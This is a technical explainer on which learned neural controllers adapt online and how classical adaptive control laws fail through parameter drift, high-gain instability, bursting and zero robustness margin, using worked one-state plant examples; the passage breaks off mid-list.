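# Which learned controllers adapt online, and where the comparison with classical adaptive control fails

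## What it means for a learned controller to adapt online

A learned controller is a neural network, trained on data, that computes the inputs to a physical or engineered system, which control engineers call the plant. These inputs might be the thrust of a drone's motors, the torque at a robot's joints or the valve settings of a cooling system. Many times a second, the controller measures the plant, computes an input and applies it. Each input affects the measurements that determine later inputs, forming a feedback loop. Engineers want this loop to be stable, meaning that a plant that starts near its target stays near it or returns to it.

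The system that a controller operates can change after the controller is designed, as when a drone picks up a load, a joint gets fresh grease, or a filter clogs. Adaptive control, a branch of engineering that took shape in the 1950s and 1960s, deals with such changes by letting the controller revise its own parameters during operation. These revisions can go wrong. For instance, noise can make the parameters move gradually away from useful values, a failure called parameter drift. Researchers now describe many learned controllers as adaptive too, but these controllers work in quite different ways, and only some of them contain anything that could drift as the parameters of classical adaptive controllers did.

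### Policies, weights and internal state

In machine learning, a controller is usually called a policy, a rule that maps what the controller measures (the observation) to an input to the system it controls (the action). *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) uses "policy" and "controller" for the same object. When the policy is a neural network, its weights are the adjustable numbers that determine which action it outputs for each observation.

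Most of the networks at issue got their weights from reinforcement learning. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991), in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, trace the method to the common-sense idea that an action should become more likely when a satisfactory state of affairs follows it. In current practice, the designer defines a reward, a number that scores each step, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the expected sum of rewards. Training mostly happens in a simulator, where a crash does no damage and the policy can make millions of attempts.

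A network can also carry information from one time step to the next while its weights stay fixed. A recurrent network feeds some of its intermediate values, called hidden values, back in at the next step. A transformer stores a stretch of past inputs, called its context, and computes each output from all of it, with some entries influencing the output more than others depending on their content. The hidden values or the context make up the controller's internal state.

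A simpler design gives the network a recent history. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) defines the history at time t as the last H observations and the last H actions, where H is the context length. The policy maps the current observation and this history to an action. The history must include actions because the controller can learn little about the plant from its response without a record of what caused that response.

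### Three controllers on one plant

Take about the simplest plant that can run away:

dx/dt = a x + u + d

Here x is the deviation from the target, u is the controller's input, d is an outside disturbance, and a is a constant that the designer does not know. If a is above zero and there is no input, the deviation grows, like the tilt of an upright broom once it starts to fall. Suppose training covered plants with values of a from 0 to 2.

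A frozen policy has fixed weights and no memory, so it always gives the same response to the same observation. Suppose the policy is u = −3x. When d = 0, the loop obeys dx/dt = (a − 3)x, so the deviation shrinks for every a below 3, which includes the whole trained range.

A history-conditioned controller also has fixed weights, but its response depends on recent observations and actions. Suppose it applies u = −(â + 1)x, where â is an estimate of a. Without a disturbance, dx/dt − u equals a x at every moment, so the controller can calculate a from a short window of recent values of x and u, provided that x was not zero throughout. If â is right, the loop obeys dx/dt = −x for any value of a. The advantage over the frozen policy is that this controller uses less input, a third as much at a = 0. Machine-learning researchers also call this kind of adjustment in-context adaptation. *From Static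 Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends history-dependent decisions even where the controller can measure the plant's full state, because limited training data leaves the plant's behaviour uncertain. This applies to the example here, where the controller measures x but does not know a.

We make the important assumption that the estimate â cannot leave the range from 0 to 2. A real network has no such explicit limit, but it learned its map from histories to inputs using only histories from plants in the trained range, so we can't know what it will compute for other histories without measuring. The hard limit stands in for this unknown behavior.

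A weight-updating controller keeps changing its network weights using data gathered while it operates. A simple example is u = −kx with dk/dt = x², which is in effect a network with a single weight, k, that grows as long as the deviation x is nonzero.

Suppose d = 0 throughout, and the plant runs at a = 1 until a jumps to 4 at a moment when x = 1.

Under the frozen policy the loop becomes dx/dt = (4 − 3)x = x, so the deviation grows as e^t and reaches 20 after three units of time.

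The history-conditioned controller starts off worse. At the jump â is still 1, so the input is −2x and the deviation grows at rate 2. As the window fills with data from after the jump, the raw estimate climbs towards 4, but the limit holds â at 2. The memory works as designed, but the controller cannot represent the correct value. Once â reaches 2, the input is −3x, the same as the frozen policy's, and the deviation grows at rate 1 from a larger starting value.

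For the weight-updating controller, suppose that k = 3 at the jump. The loop then obeys two equations:

dx/dt = (4 − k)x and dk/dt = x²

Dividing the first by the second removes time and gives dx/dk = (4 − k)/x, or x dx = (4 − k) dk. Integrating both sides gives

x² + (k − 4)² = constant

and the starting point x = 1, k = 3 makes the constant 1 + 1 = 2. So the pair (k, x) moves along a circle of radius √2 around the point k = 4, x = 0. Since x² is never negative, k can only rise. The deviation grows until k reaches 4, where x peaks at √2, about 1.41. After that the factor 4 − k is negative and x shrinks, until the path meets the axis at k = 4 + √2, about 5.41. There x is zero and k stops. Solving for time as well puts the peak at t = 0.62, and by t = 3, when the frozen policy has let the deviation reach 20, it is down to about 0.1.

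This example does not show that changing weights is better. If training had covered values of a up to 5, the history-conditioned controller would have recovered within roughly one window's length and kept no trace of the episode afterwards. The updating rule also allows a large deviation before it recovers, and the numbers above understate how large it can be. For any a, starting from x₀ and k₀, the circle has radius √(x₀² + (k₀ − a)²), so a jump to a = 40 from the same starting point would send x to about 37 before bringing it back. A drone would have hit the wall before recovering. Nor does the final value of k identify a, since k stopped at 5.41 because the deviation vanished, and any value above 4 would have been enough. Vernade and colleagues count it as an achievement of adaptive control that many of its laws secure good tracking without persistent excitation, that is, without signals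 that vary enough at all times to reveal the plant's parameters.

The rule dk/dt = x² is related to a well-known control law. In 1983 Stephen Morse asked whether any control law could stabilise dy/dt = ay + bu with both a and b unknown, including the sign of b, and Roger Nussbaum found one. As Åström (1987) describes it in *Adaptive Control*, a parameter θ grows according to dθ/dt = y² and the input is y θ² cos θ, so as θ grows the gain swings between positive and negative values until one of them works. In a simulation, the controller began with the wrong sign and recovered. Åström adds that the law may generate "quite violent control actions" and that he chose the starting conditions with care.

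### Three questions for any controller

The toy controllers are easy to tell apart because their formulas are given. Real systems can be told apart by asking what persists from one time step to the next and alters the response, what signal drives it, and what bounds it.

| Controller | What persists and alters the response | What drives it | What bounds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, u = −3x | Nothing | Nothing | No bound needed |
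| History-conditioned, u = −(â + 1)x | The window of recent x and u, and through it â | The plant's responses to recent inputs | The trained range, and the length of the window |
| Weight-updating, u = −kx | The weight k | The squared deviation x² | Nothing |

The last column is the most informative about failure. A bad stretch of data can mislead â for only one window, because the data then drop out. But k retains the effect of all past data, so a disturbance that keeps x away from zero would make k rise indefinitely. The bound on â also limits what the controller can adapt to, as the jump to a = 4 showed. Engineers call this kind of mismatch between training and use distribution shift.

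The classical criterion for adaptive control is close to asking whether the controller's parameters change. *Concepts, Methods and Techniques in Adaptive Control* gives a broad and a narrow definition. The broad definition covers any controller that uses information gathered in operation as well as information available beforehand. Taken literally, it includes nearly every feedback controller, since a measurement is information gathered in operation. The narrow definition requires a fixed structure with adjustable parameters and a mechanism that adjusts them. This excludes a recurrent network with fixed weights, even if one of its hidden values does precisely the job of â.

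Dual control, a design from control theory, removes the distinction between parameters and memory. As Åström describes it, an estimator maintains a probability distribution over all the unknowns, both the plant's parameters and its state, and a fixed function maps that distribution to an input. The designer computes the function in advance, so only the distribution changes during operation. Åström notes that such a controller can handle very rapid changes in the plant, and in one of his simulations it works with a gain that varies tenfold and reverses sign. When its estimates are poor, it also makes small deliberate disturbances, which he calls probing. Exact solutions exist only for very simple plants. A history-conditioned controller has the same architecture, but its estimator is trained rather than designed, and its training range corresponds to the prior distribution.

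In conventional adaptive control, the separation between parameters and state is real and useful. Åström (1989), in *Adaptive Control*, observes that the parameters typically change more slowly than the plant's state, and much of the analysis relies on averaging over the faster state. A learned controller's internal state need not change slowly, which is one reason results about adaptive laws may not carry over to memory.

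### Mixed cases

Many working systems combine a trained network with something else, and then it matters where one draws the boundary of "the controller".

In *DATT*, Huang, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to control a 40-gram quadrotor drone. They used reinforcement learning in a simulator, where they subjected the drone to random forces and gave the network the true force as one of its inputs. The real drone has no sensor for that force, so a classical method, L1 adaptive control, estimates it. The method predicts the drone's velocity from the thrust and the current force estimate, compares the prediction with the measured velocity, revises the estimate to account for the gap, and filters out rapid fluctuations. The network's weights do not change after training. In a test on a zigzag path in unsteady wind, with a cardboard plate hanging from the drone to catch the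 air, the drone was able to fly with the estimate but crashed without it.

The network alone is a frozen policy, but combined with the estimator it can produce different thrusts for the same position and velocity, depending on what the estimator has accumulated. The combination therefore belongs with the history-conditioned controllers, though unusually, an engineer wrote the rule for its memory and can analyse it. Huang and colleagues point out that a learned estimator could replace the classical one. They tried Rapid Motor Adaptation, in which a second network infers the conditions from recent states and actions, and found it less robust on drones than the classical estimator.

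In the one-state plant, such an estimator can keep the frozen policy stable after the jump to a = 4 if the estimator is fast enough and the network keeps subtracting the disturbance estimate d̂ correctly however large it gets. The policy with the estimate subtracted is u = −3x − d̂, and the estimator assumes a = 1. After the jump, the plant departs from the estimator's model by 3x, which the estimator treats as a disturbance. If d̂ followed 3x instantly, the loop would obey dx/dt = −2x and the jump would hardly matter, but a filter makes d̂ lag. With a lag of τ, the loop becomes dx/dt = x − d̂ and τ dd̂/dt = 3x − d̂, which is stable if τ is below 1 and unstable if it is above. At the start of each training run, Huang and colleagues drew disturbances of up to 3.5 m/s² along each axis, and whether a network subtracts much larger values correctly again has to be tested.

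The classical part can also sit between the network and the plant. In *Integration of Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Control and Learning*, Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues (2021) put a policy trained offline in an outer loop and an adaptive law in an inner one. The adaptive law steers the real plant towards the behaviour that the policy would produce on the nominal plant. Vernade and colleagues tried a version of this on the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. They trained a policy, fixed it, and then halved the damping of every joint, as lubrication might. Performance fell drastically. Adding a low-level controller with constant gains helped only slightly, but one whose gains followed an adaptive law restored the robot's ability to run.

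To get that result, Vernade and colleagues adapted only one gain per joint, used a step size of 10⁻⁷ to prevent instability, and clamped the gain between −0.3 and 0.3. They also replaced the usual error signal with a one-step prediction error, so the theoretical guarantee no longer holds. No network weights change, so this is not strictly a weight-updating controller. But it does have persistent parameters that are driven by an error and bounded by a clamp, and those are the properties that matter for drift.

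If a company logs data from its robots and sends out a newly trained network every month, the weights stay fixed between releases. Each release is therefore a frozen policy or a history-conditioned controller, depending on its design. Process engineers have long had an equivalent. Åström describes auto-tuning, in which the adaptation loop runs until performance is satisfactory and the operator then disconnects it, leaving the parameters fixed. In his 1989 survey of industrial products, he remarks that automatic tuning is often enough. Monthly retraining can handle changes in the plant that are slow compared with the release cycle, but it can't handle the jump to a = 4. Under the frozen policy, the deviation passes 22,000 after ten units of time, before a new release can arrive. Retraining still forms a feedback loop through the engineers, since each network shapes the data used to train its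 successor, but people can inspect how the new weights behave before anything depends on them.

A controller can use both memory and weight updates, and experimenters can then remove one and keep the other. *History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain* (2026) did this for controllers of a simulated population of neurons. Removing the history from a learned predictor made it substantially worse when the population's sensitivity was low or moderate, but at higher sensitivity the version without history was better. A linear model with the same history, updated online, was the best or nearly the best controller across almost the whole range of sensitivities. At the lower of two noise levels, most of the benefit of updating came from estimating one number, how strongly inputs acted on the population, so an elaborate adaptive system may be doing little more than this.

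The same division appears in work on language-model agents, programs that use a text-generating network to carry out tasks. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares a stateless baseline with fourteen mechanisms: four ways of keeping past attempts in the context, two rules for updating weights, and the eight combinations of a context method with an update rule.

### Where the comparison came from

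The claim that reinforcement learning is a form of adaptive control goes back at least to a paper that Sutton and colleagues presented at the 1991 American Control Conference. They divided control problems into two kinds. In regulation and tracking, the designer supplies a target or a path and the controller must hold the plant to it. In optimal control, the controller must maximise or minimise some quantity, and the designer need not supply a path. Their example of optimal control was a walking robot. The right trajectory for its limbs is hard to write down, but the designer can ask it to move forward, stay upright and avoid damage.

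Adaptive control had concentrated on regulation and tracking. The few adaptive methods for optimal control were almost all indirect, meaning that they estimated a model of the plant and recomputed the best control from it at each step. (The controller with â is indirect in this sense, and the one with dk/dt = x² is direct.) Recomputing the control takes little computation for a linear plant but can take a prohibitive amount for a nonlinear optimal control problem. Sutton and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as a direct method that avoids this step by learning the control without a model.

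Their main exhibit was Q-learning. The controller keeps a table with an entry Q(x, u) for every state x and action u, an estimate of the total future reward from taking u in x and acting optimally thereafter, with later rewards counting for less. After each step, with reward r and new state x′, it revises one entry:

Q(x, u) ← Q(x, u) + β [ r + γ max Q(x′, ·) − Q(x, u) ]

Here γ, which is below 1, discounts the future, and β is a step size that shrinks over time. The term in brackets is the difference between the table's old estimate and a new estimate based on one more step of experience. Christopher Watkins had proved that the table converges to the correct values with probability one if the controller keeps trying every action in every state. Vernade and colleagues liken that condition to persistent excitation.

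So a convergence theorem supported the 1991 comparison, but only for tables. For large problems, Sutton and colleagues proposed replacing the table with a function that has adjustable parameters, such as a neural network. They acknowledged that nobody yet knew how the convergence guarantees would extend to such functions, even to ones linear in their parameters. Thirty-five years later, this is still only partly understood. According to Vernade and colleagues, theory covers linear functions fairly well, but the basic value update can diverge with nonlinear ones, and the standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms have no guarantees.

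The comparison has a second limit. Sutton and colleagues applied the word "adaptive" to the learner, a controller that revises its estimates while it runs the plant. The usual practice today is to run the learner in a simulator, stop it, and install the resulting policy. Like a tuned regulator, that policy is the product of an adaptive process, but if it is frozen, it does not adapt any further. The analogy as they meant it therefore applies only to controllers that update their weights while running the plant.

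*Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues, 2019) compares the two fields' update rules. The standard adaptive law changes each parameter at a rate proportional to the measured error times the signal that the parameter multiplies. In the one-state plant, where the error is x and k multiplies −x, the law gives dk/dt = x². Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, has the same form in discrete steps. The safety modifications to the adaptive law also have counterparts in machine learning. Leakage, a term that pulls parameters back towards a fixed value, corresponds to a common penalty on large weights, and halting adaptation when the error is small resembles stopping training early.

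The match is closest where the parameter error immediately affects the output error, as when a network fits a fixed set of examples. In a feedback loop, the parameter error first passes through the plant's dynamics, and Gaudio and colleagues note that the simple law is then provably stable only for certain classes of plant. The one-state plant with d = 0 belongs to such a class, but not if there is a delay between u and its effect.

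## Proofs and counterexamples from classical adaptive control

By about 1980, control theorists had proved that several adaptive laws keep their plants stable. Within a few years, simulations showed that the same laws could make ordinary plants unstable. The proofs were correct, but they relied on assumptions that no physical plant satisfies. Examples small enough to work by hand show what goes wrong when each assumption fails.

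### The MIT rule and the Lyapunov-based law

The MIT rule dates from work on aircraft at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1950s. The designer specifies a reference model, an equation for the response y_m that the plant's output y ought to have to a command r. With e = y − y_m for the error, the rule moves an adjustable parameter θ in whichever direction makes e² smaller:

dθ/dt = −γ e ∂e/∂θ

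The constant γ, called the adaptation gain, sets how fast θ adapts. The rule is gradient descent, except that the designer computes ∂e/∂θ as if θ were constant, even though the rule keeps changing it. The approximation is good if θ changes slowly compared with the plant, but the rule does not ensure this.

Suppose the plant is dy/dt = −y + bθr, where b is positive but unknown, and the model is dy_m/dt = −y_m + r. The correct value of θ is θ* = 1/b. Since θr passes through the plant's lag before it affects y, ∂e/∂θ equals b y_m, and the rule becomes dθ/dt = −γ e y_m, where γ now includes the unknown factor b.

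Lyapunov-based design, named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, starts from the proof instead. The designer picks a quantity V that is zero when all the errors are zero and positive otherwise, then looks for a law under which V cannot rise. In the example the error obeys de/dt = −e + b(θ − θ*)r. With

V = e²/2 + (b/2γ)(θ − θ*)²

the derivative is

dV/dt = −e² + b(θ − θ*) [ r e + (1/γ) dθ/dt ]

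The designer knows neither b nor θ*, but can make the bracket vanish without them by choosing

dθ/dt = −γ e r

That leaves dV/dt = −e², so V never exceeds its starting value, and e and θ stay bounded. V also cannot fall below zero, so the integral of e² over time is finite, and e converges to zero if the command is bounded. The only change from the MIT rule is that r replaces y_m.

The law dk/dt = x² for the one-state plant comes from the same construction. With d = 0 and V = x²/2 + (k − a − 1)²/2, we get dV/dt = (a − k)x² + (k − a − 1)x² = −x², so the deviation converges to zero for any a and any starting point.

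### What the proof needs

Xargay, Dobrokhodov and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, give a general version for linear plants with one input and one output. The law is dθ/dt = −Γ e ω, where Γ is a matrix of adaptation gains and ω lists the signals that the parameters multiply: the command, the output, and filtered copies of the input and output. The error tends to zero for every bounded command if the designer knows the sign of the plant's input gain, an upper limit on its order (roughly, the number of first-order lags needed to describe it) and its relative degree (the number of times one must differentiate the output before the input appears). It must also be possible to cancel the plant's dynamics without the input growing forever. The parameters converge to their correct values only if the command also varies enough.

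The one-state plant shows why these conditions matter. If the input acts with the opposite sign, so that dx/dt = ax − u, then u = −kx gives dx/dt = (a + k)x, and increasing k makes the deviation grow faster instead of restraining it. Nussbaum's law does not require the sign to be known. A disturbance d adds a term xd to dV/dt, which becomes −x² + xd, so V can rise whenever x is smaller than d. An extra lag between u and x prevents the cancellation, because the parameter error no longer appears directly in the equation for dx/dt.

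In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) express the condition on lags in terms of frequency. A sinusoid that enters the part of the loop that turns parameter error into output error comes out shifted by some angle. The proof requires that angle to stay within 90 degrees at every frequency. Rohrs and colleagues point out that models of physical systems become very inaccurate about this angle at high frequencies.

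### Drift

Now let a bounded disturbance act on the one-state plant with a = 1:

dx/dt = x + u + d, u = −kx, dk/dt = x²

Consider the path x = (1+t)^(−2/5), k = 5(1+t)^(1/5). Differentiating k gives (1+t)^(−4/5), which is x², so the path obeys the adaptive law. The disturbance that produces it follows from the plant's equation:

d = dx/dt − x + kx = 5(1+t)^(−1/5) − (1+t)^(−2/5) − (2/5)(1+t)^(−7/5)

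At t = 0 this is 5 − 1 − 0.4 = 3.6. Its derivative is negative from then on, so d never exceeds 3.6, and it decays to zero.

| t | Disturbance d | Deviation x | Input u | Gain k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.60 | 1 | −5 | 5 |
| 31 | 2.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 | 10 |
| 1,023 | 1.19 | 0.063 | −1.25 | 20 |
| 32,767 | 0.61 | 0.016 | −0.63 | 40 |

An operator watching this plant would see the deviation and the control effort both shrinking, but k grows without limit, doubling every time 1 + t grows by a factor of 32. k is a running total of x², and x² falls more slowly than 1/t, which is too slow for the total to converge.

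The same happens for a range of exponents. Nguyen's *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited* analyses a family of disturbances under which the state of such a plant decays as (1+t)^p. For any p above −1/2 and up to −1/3, the state, the input and the disturbance stay bounded, but the gain does not. For the case Nguyen simulates, with p = −5/12 and a tenfold adaptation gain, the formula gives a gain of magnitude about 188 after 5,000 time units, when the state has fallen to 0.03.

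A constant disturbance has the same effect. The deviation then stays near d/(k − a), which is never zero, so k − a grows roughly as the cube root of 3d²t. The time k takes to reach a given large value is therefore proportional to 1/d². A disturbance a tenth the size still drives k to that value, but takes a hundred times as long. Fast sensor noise also drives the drift, because the law squares the sensor reading and squared noise does not average to zero.

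### High-gain instability

For the plant as written, drift in k is harmless, because a larger k only holds x closer to zero. Drift can cause instability when the real plant contains something that the equation omits, such as a delay. If the input takes 0.1 time units to act, the loop dx/dt = x(t) − k x(t − 0.1) with fixed k is stable only when k is between 1 and about 15.1. Above that, each correction arrives so late that x has already swung back, and the correction pushes it further.

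On the drifting path, k reaches 15 at t = 242 (a delay would alter the path slightly). Shortly afterwards, the deviation begins to oscillate with growing amplitude. The oscillation increases x², so k rises faster and the loop becomes more unstable. Because dk/dt = x² is never negative, k cannot fall and the loop cannot recover.

The adaptation gain γ can destabilise a loop too. Return to the plant in which θ multiplies the command, with b = 1, and suppose that the designer has overlooked a second lag equal to the one in the model, so that d²y/dt² + 2 dy/dt + y = θr. Hold r constant and let y_m settle at r. Then the MIT rule and the Lyapunov-based law coincide: dθ/dt = −γ r (y − r). Differentiating the plant's equation and substituting the law gives

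d³y/dt³ + 2 d²y/dt² + dy/dt + γr² (y − r) = 0

The output settles only if γr² is below 2. Without the overlooked lag, the same derivation gives d²y/dt² + dy/dt + γr²(y − r) = 0, and the output settles for every positive γ. With or without the lag, the plant is stable for any fixed θ, so the instability comes from the adaptation alone.

Because the limit is on γr², a larger command can make a stable loop unstable. With γ = 1, a command of 1 works but a command of 2 produces growing oscillations, so an engineer who tested only the smaller command would have no warning. This cannot happen with a fixed linear controller, whose stability does not depend on the size of the command. Rohrs and colleagues stress that the stability of an adaptive loop depends on the commands and disturbances it receives.

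Nguyen shows that the delay a standard adaptive loop can tolerate shrinks to zero as the adaptation gain tends to infinity. In one of Nguyen's simulations, two milliseconds of delay made the standard law unstable. An instability of adaptive control had already contributed to the crash of an X-15 research aircraft in the 1960s.

### Slow instability

Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, proved that adapting very slowly does not guarantee stability, and found the boundary between the signals for which slow adaptation is stable and those for which it is unstable.

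Write φ for the signal that the parameter multiplies, θ̃ for the parameter error, and H for the dynamics that turn φθ̃ into output error. The law is then dθ̃/dt = −γ φ H[φθ̃]. When γ is small, θ̃ hardly moves during one cycle of φ, so it can come outside the H, and what matters is the average over a cycle:

dθ̃/dt ≈ −γ R θ̃, where R is the average of φ · H[φ]

The parameter error decays if R is positive and grows if R is negative. For a signal made of several sinusoids, R is a sum with one term per frequency. Each term is the mean square of φ at that frequency times Re H, which is the gain there times the cosine of the phase shift. When the phase shift passes 90 degrees, the cosine becomes negative, so the output error has mostly the opposite sign to the signal that caused it and the law pushes the parameter the wrong way.

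In the two-lag plant above, φ is the command and Re H at frequency ω is (1 − ω²)/(1 + ω²)², which equals 0.48 at ω = 0.5 and −0.08 at ω = 3. Slow adaptation is therefore stable under the command A sin 0.5t + B sin 3t if 0.48A² exceeds 0.08B², or B is less than about 2.45 times A. With sin 3t alone, R is −0.04 and the parameter error grows as e^(0.04γt). Halving γ only halves the growth rate, whereas in the high-gain example a smaller γ restored stability.

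With several parameters, R becomes a matrix. Slow adaptation is stable if all eigenvalues of R have positive real parts, and unstable if any has a negative real part. Poor excitation makes an eigenvalue zero. The adaptation law then neither corrects nor worsens errors in some combination of the parameters, and small disturbances can make that combination drift.

Kokotovic and colleagues assume that the plant is already stable, that γ is small enough, and that φ is bounded and does not depend on the parameters. The last assumption holds in the two-lag example but fails for feedback, because a feedback gain multiplies the plant's output, which changes with the gain. The criterion is therefore valid for feedback only near a given solution. Within that limit, it is far easier to meet than a requirement on every frequency, because it concerns only the frequencies present. Kokotovic and colleagues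 also suggest filtering the signals to suppress the harmful frequencies, which requires knowing roughly what those frequencies are.

### The Rohrs counterexample

Rohrs and colleagues put the standard law on a plant that looks easy to control:

y = [2/(s + 1)] · [229/(s² + 30s + 229)] u

Here s stands for differentiation with respect to time. The designer models only the first factor, a single lag. The second factor is a pair of well-damped lags about fifteen times faster, which barely affects slow signals. The reference model is 3/(s + 3), and the controller is u = k_y y + k_r r, with both adaptation gains set to 1. Without the fast factor, k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5 would match the reference model exactly. The simulations started from k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14. With fixed gains, the full plant is stable for every k_y between about −17 and 0.5, so the initial k_y was well inside the stable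 range.

| Command r | Disturbance at the output | Outcome | Time plotted (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable | 20 |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability seen | 20 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable | 72 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seems to settle, k_y drifts, then unstable | 560 |
| 0 | 3.0 (constant) | Output settles with an error, k_y drifts, then unstable | 1,120 |

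Rohrs and colleagues base their explanation on how the adaptive law responds to a sinusoid. The law multiplies the error by a signal w, integrates the product, and multiplies the result by w again to form part of the input. If w contains c sin ω₀t and the error is a sin ω₀t, the product contains ac sin²ω₀t. This term averages ac/2, so its integral grows as (ac/2)t, and a bounded error produces an unbounded parameter. Rohrs and colleagues describe the operation as having infinite gain, which means that no fixed number limits the ratio of output size to input size.

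This can destabilise the loop in two ways. After the second multiplication by w, the input contains a sinusoid at ω₀ whose amplitude grows with time. If the rest of the loop shifts that frequency by 180 degrees, the feedback reinforces the sinusoid and the signals grow. In this plant the 180-degree shift occurs where ω² = 259, or 16.1 rad/s, whatever the value of k_y. Rohrs and colleagues chose that frequency for this reason, and in their first run the plant went unstable while the parameters were still well inside the range where it would be stable if they were held fixed.

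At other frequencies the sinusoid does not build up, but the parameters still drift until k_y leaves the stable range. The run with the constant disturbance can be checked by hand. With r = 0, the measured output settles near d/(1 − 2k_y), and k_y falls at a rate equal to the square of that output. Integrating shows that (1 − 2k_y)³ rises by 6d² every second, so with d = 3, k_y passes −17 at about 800 seconds. The oscillation then needs time to become visible, which fits a run plotted to 1,120 seconds. The calculation also gives the 1/d² rule from the one-state plant, and Rohrs and colleagues report the same dependence on the disturbance that remains at the output.

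In an earlier version of the paper, circulated under the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) wrote that existing algorithms cannot be used for practical adaptive control, because the physical system "will eventually become unstable". In the milder journal version, they say that instability is likely if engineers implement the algorithms as published on plants with unmodelled dynamics, and they recommend the algorithms only where there is a safety net, such as a switch to a stable backup controller. They add that sufficient excitation might help, but warn that the modelling error the loop could then tolerate may be extremely small.

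Åström, in a commentary printed with Rohrs and colleagues' journal paper, accepted the simulations but thought that infinite gain did not fully explain the instability. A constant command provides enough information to determine one parameter, and the controller was adjusting two. For a constant command, this plant's output matches the model whenever k_r + k_y = 1/2, which is a line in the plane of the two gains. The gains start close to this line, with a sum of 0.49. The data cannot distinguish between points on the line, so disturbances can push the gains along it and, if they go far enough, into the unstable region. A sinusoidal command of low enough frequency and large enough size would determine both gains and prevent the drift. Åström's rule was "don't fit a model to bad data", so where the engineer cannot choose the command, he suggested monitoring the excitation and, when it is too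 weak, adding small perturbations or switching off adaptation.

The two accounts differ less than their tone suggests. The first run in the table shows that excitation alone is not enough. Its command, a constant plus a sinusoid, was more than sufficient to determine two parameters, but about 95 per cent of the command's energy was at 16.1 rad/s, where the phase shift is worst. Åström required low-frequency excitation, and Rohrs and colleagues agreed. The remaining dispute is over whether engineers can rely on having it. A cooling system that holds a constant temperature all year has a constant command by design, so someone would have to excite it on purpose, with signals large enough to swamp the existing disturbances. Rohrs and colleagues thought this might be the only way to counter the drift, but they had no practical guidelines for doing it. They also doubted the value of filters, since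 in their analysis filtering the error only moved the destabilising input to a lower frequency.

### Bursting

Xargay and colleagues credit Åström and Brian Anderson with thoroughly explaining what Rohrs had observed. In 1985, Anderson also published an account that traced bursting to a lack of persistent excitation. The steps are easy to follow on the line k_r + k_y = 1/2.

At first the command is constant and the output matches it. The error is almost zero, so the law has little to correct, and noise moves the gains along the line of values that give the same steady output. They can drift from (k_y, k_r) = (−0.65, 1.14) to (−17, 17.5). When k_y passes −17, the loop becomes unstable and an oscillation grows. This varying signal supplies the information that was missing while the output was constant. If the law then moves the gains in the right direction, they return quickly to a stabilising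 region and the oscillation dies out. Without that excitation, the gains drift again and the sequence can repeat.

The gain k in the one-state plant cannot burst in this way because it can only rise. A burst requires parameters that can move in both directions and a temporary instability that corrects them before something breaks.

Xargay and colleagues reproduced these failures with a small unmanned aircraft. They replaced Rohrs's plant with the aircraft and its commercial autopilot, added slow, lightly damped dynamics in software, and wrapped a conventional adaptive law around the whole system to make the turn rate follow a model. In the first tests, the autopilot hardware flew a simulated aircraft. The law tracked commands at 0.1 and 0.5 rad/s. At 1 rad/s it burst, sending the autopilot turn-rate commands of up to 100 degrees per second in either direction for about twenty seconds, until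 one parameter jumped to a new value and good tracking returned. At 1.6 rad/s, where the phase shift was 180 degrees, the parameters drifted and the loop became unstable. Limits inside the autopilot protected the aircraft from these commands, and Xargay and colleagues think it would probably have been lost without them.

Each command was a constant plus one sinusoid, which is enough to determine three parameters, but the adaptive law was adjusting four. The parameters could therefore drift even without the added dynamics, and in real flight they diverged slowly without them. With the added dynamics and a command at 1.6 rad/s, the parameters drifted until the commands exceeded 100 degrees per second. When the adaptation gains were raised by 50%, the parameters drifted slowly and then suddenly blew up 110 seconds into the record.

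In the most instructive hardware test, Xargay and colleagues locked the left aileron at −6 degrees, and the adaptive law restored full tracking in about twenty seconds. When they freed the aileron, the parameters drifted and the loop went unstable, although the aircraft was back in its original condition. They were demonstrating a rival design and had tuned the conventional law by trial and error, so their results are poor evidence of how often such failures happen, but they do show that the failures are not limited to Rohrs's equations.

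### A robustness margin of zero

Simulations do not show whether a better-tuned law would have some safe margin, however small. According to Xargay and colleagues, Tryphon Georgiou and Malcolm Smith showed in 1997 that a conventional adaptive controller has zero robustness margin in the gap metric, so arbitrarily small perturbations can destabilise it. The gap metric measures the distance between two plants by comparing the pairs of input and output signals that each can produce. Two plants are close when a feedback controller that suits one also suits the other, so adding a very short delay or a very fast lag is a small change. A fixed linear controller that stabilises a linear plant always has a positive margin in this metric.

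The one-state plant makes the result plausible. With a delay τ, the loop is unstable once k exceeds roughly π/(2τ), and a bounded disturbance can push k past any value. Any delay, however short, can therefore eventually make the loop unstable.

The result applies to a conventional adaptive law with nothing added to restrain its parameters. It is also a worst-case result, showing that some tiny perturbation can destabilise the loop but not how soon. With a delay of 0.01, the gain has to reach about 156 for the loop to become unstable. The fading disturbance from the drift example would take about 30 million time units to push it there, which is almost a year if the unit is a second. A controller that restarts every morning from its original gains would never come close to that value, but one that runs for years on a steady command might.

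### What a controller needs in order to fail this way

All four failures depend on the same ingredients, and removing any one of them from the one-state example prevents the runaway.

1. Some quantity accumulates. It has to retain the effect of old data indefinitely, as k does and an estimate from a window of fixed length does not.
2. An error signal drives that quantity, and noise, a disturbance or an overlooked lag can keep the signal from averaging to zero or give it the wrong sign.
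3. The quantity feeds back into the loop. If an engineer computed k for a logbook and applied a fixed gain to the plant, k could wander anywhere without consequence.
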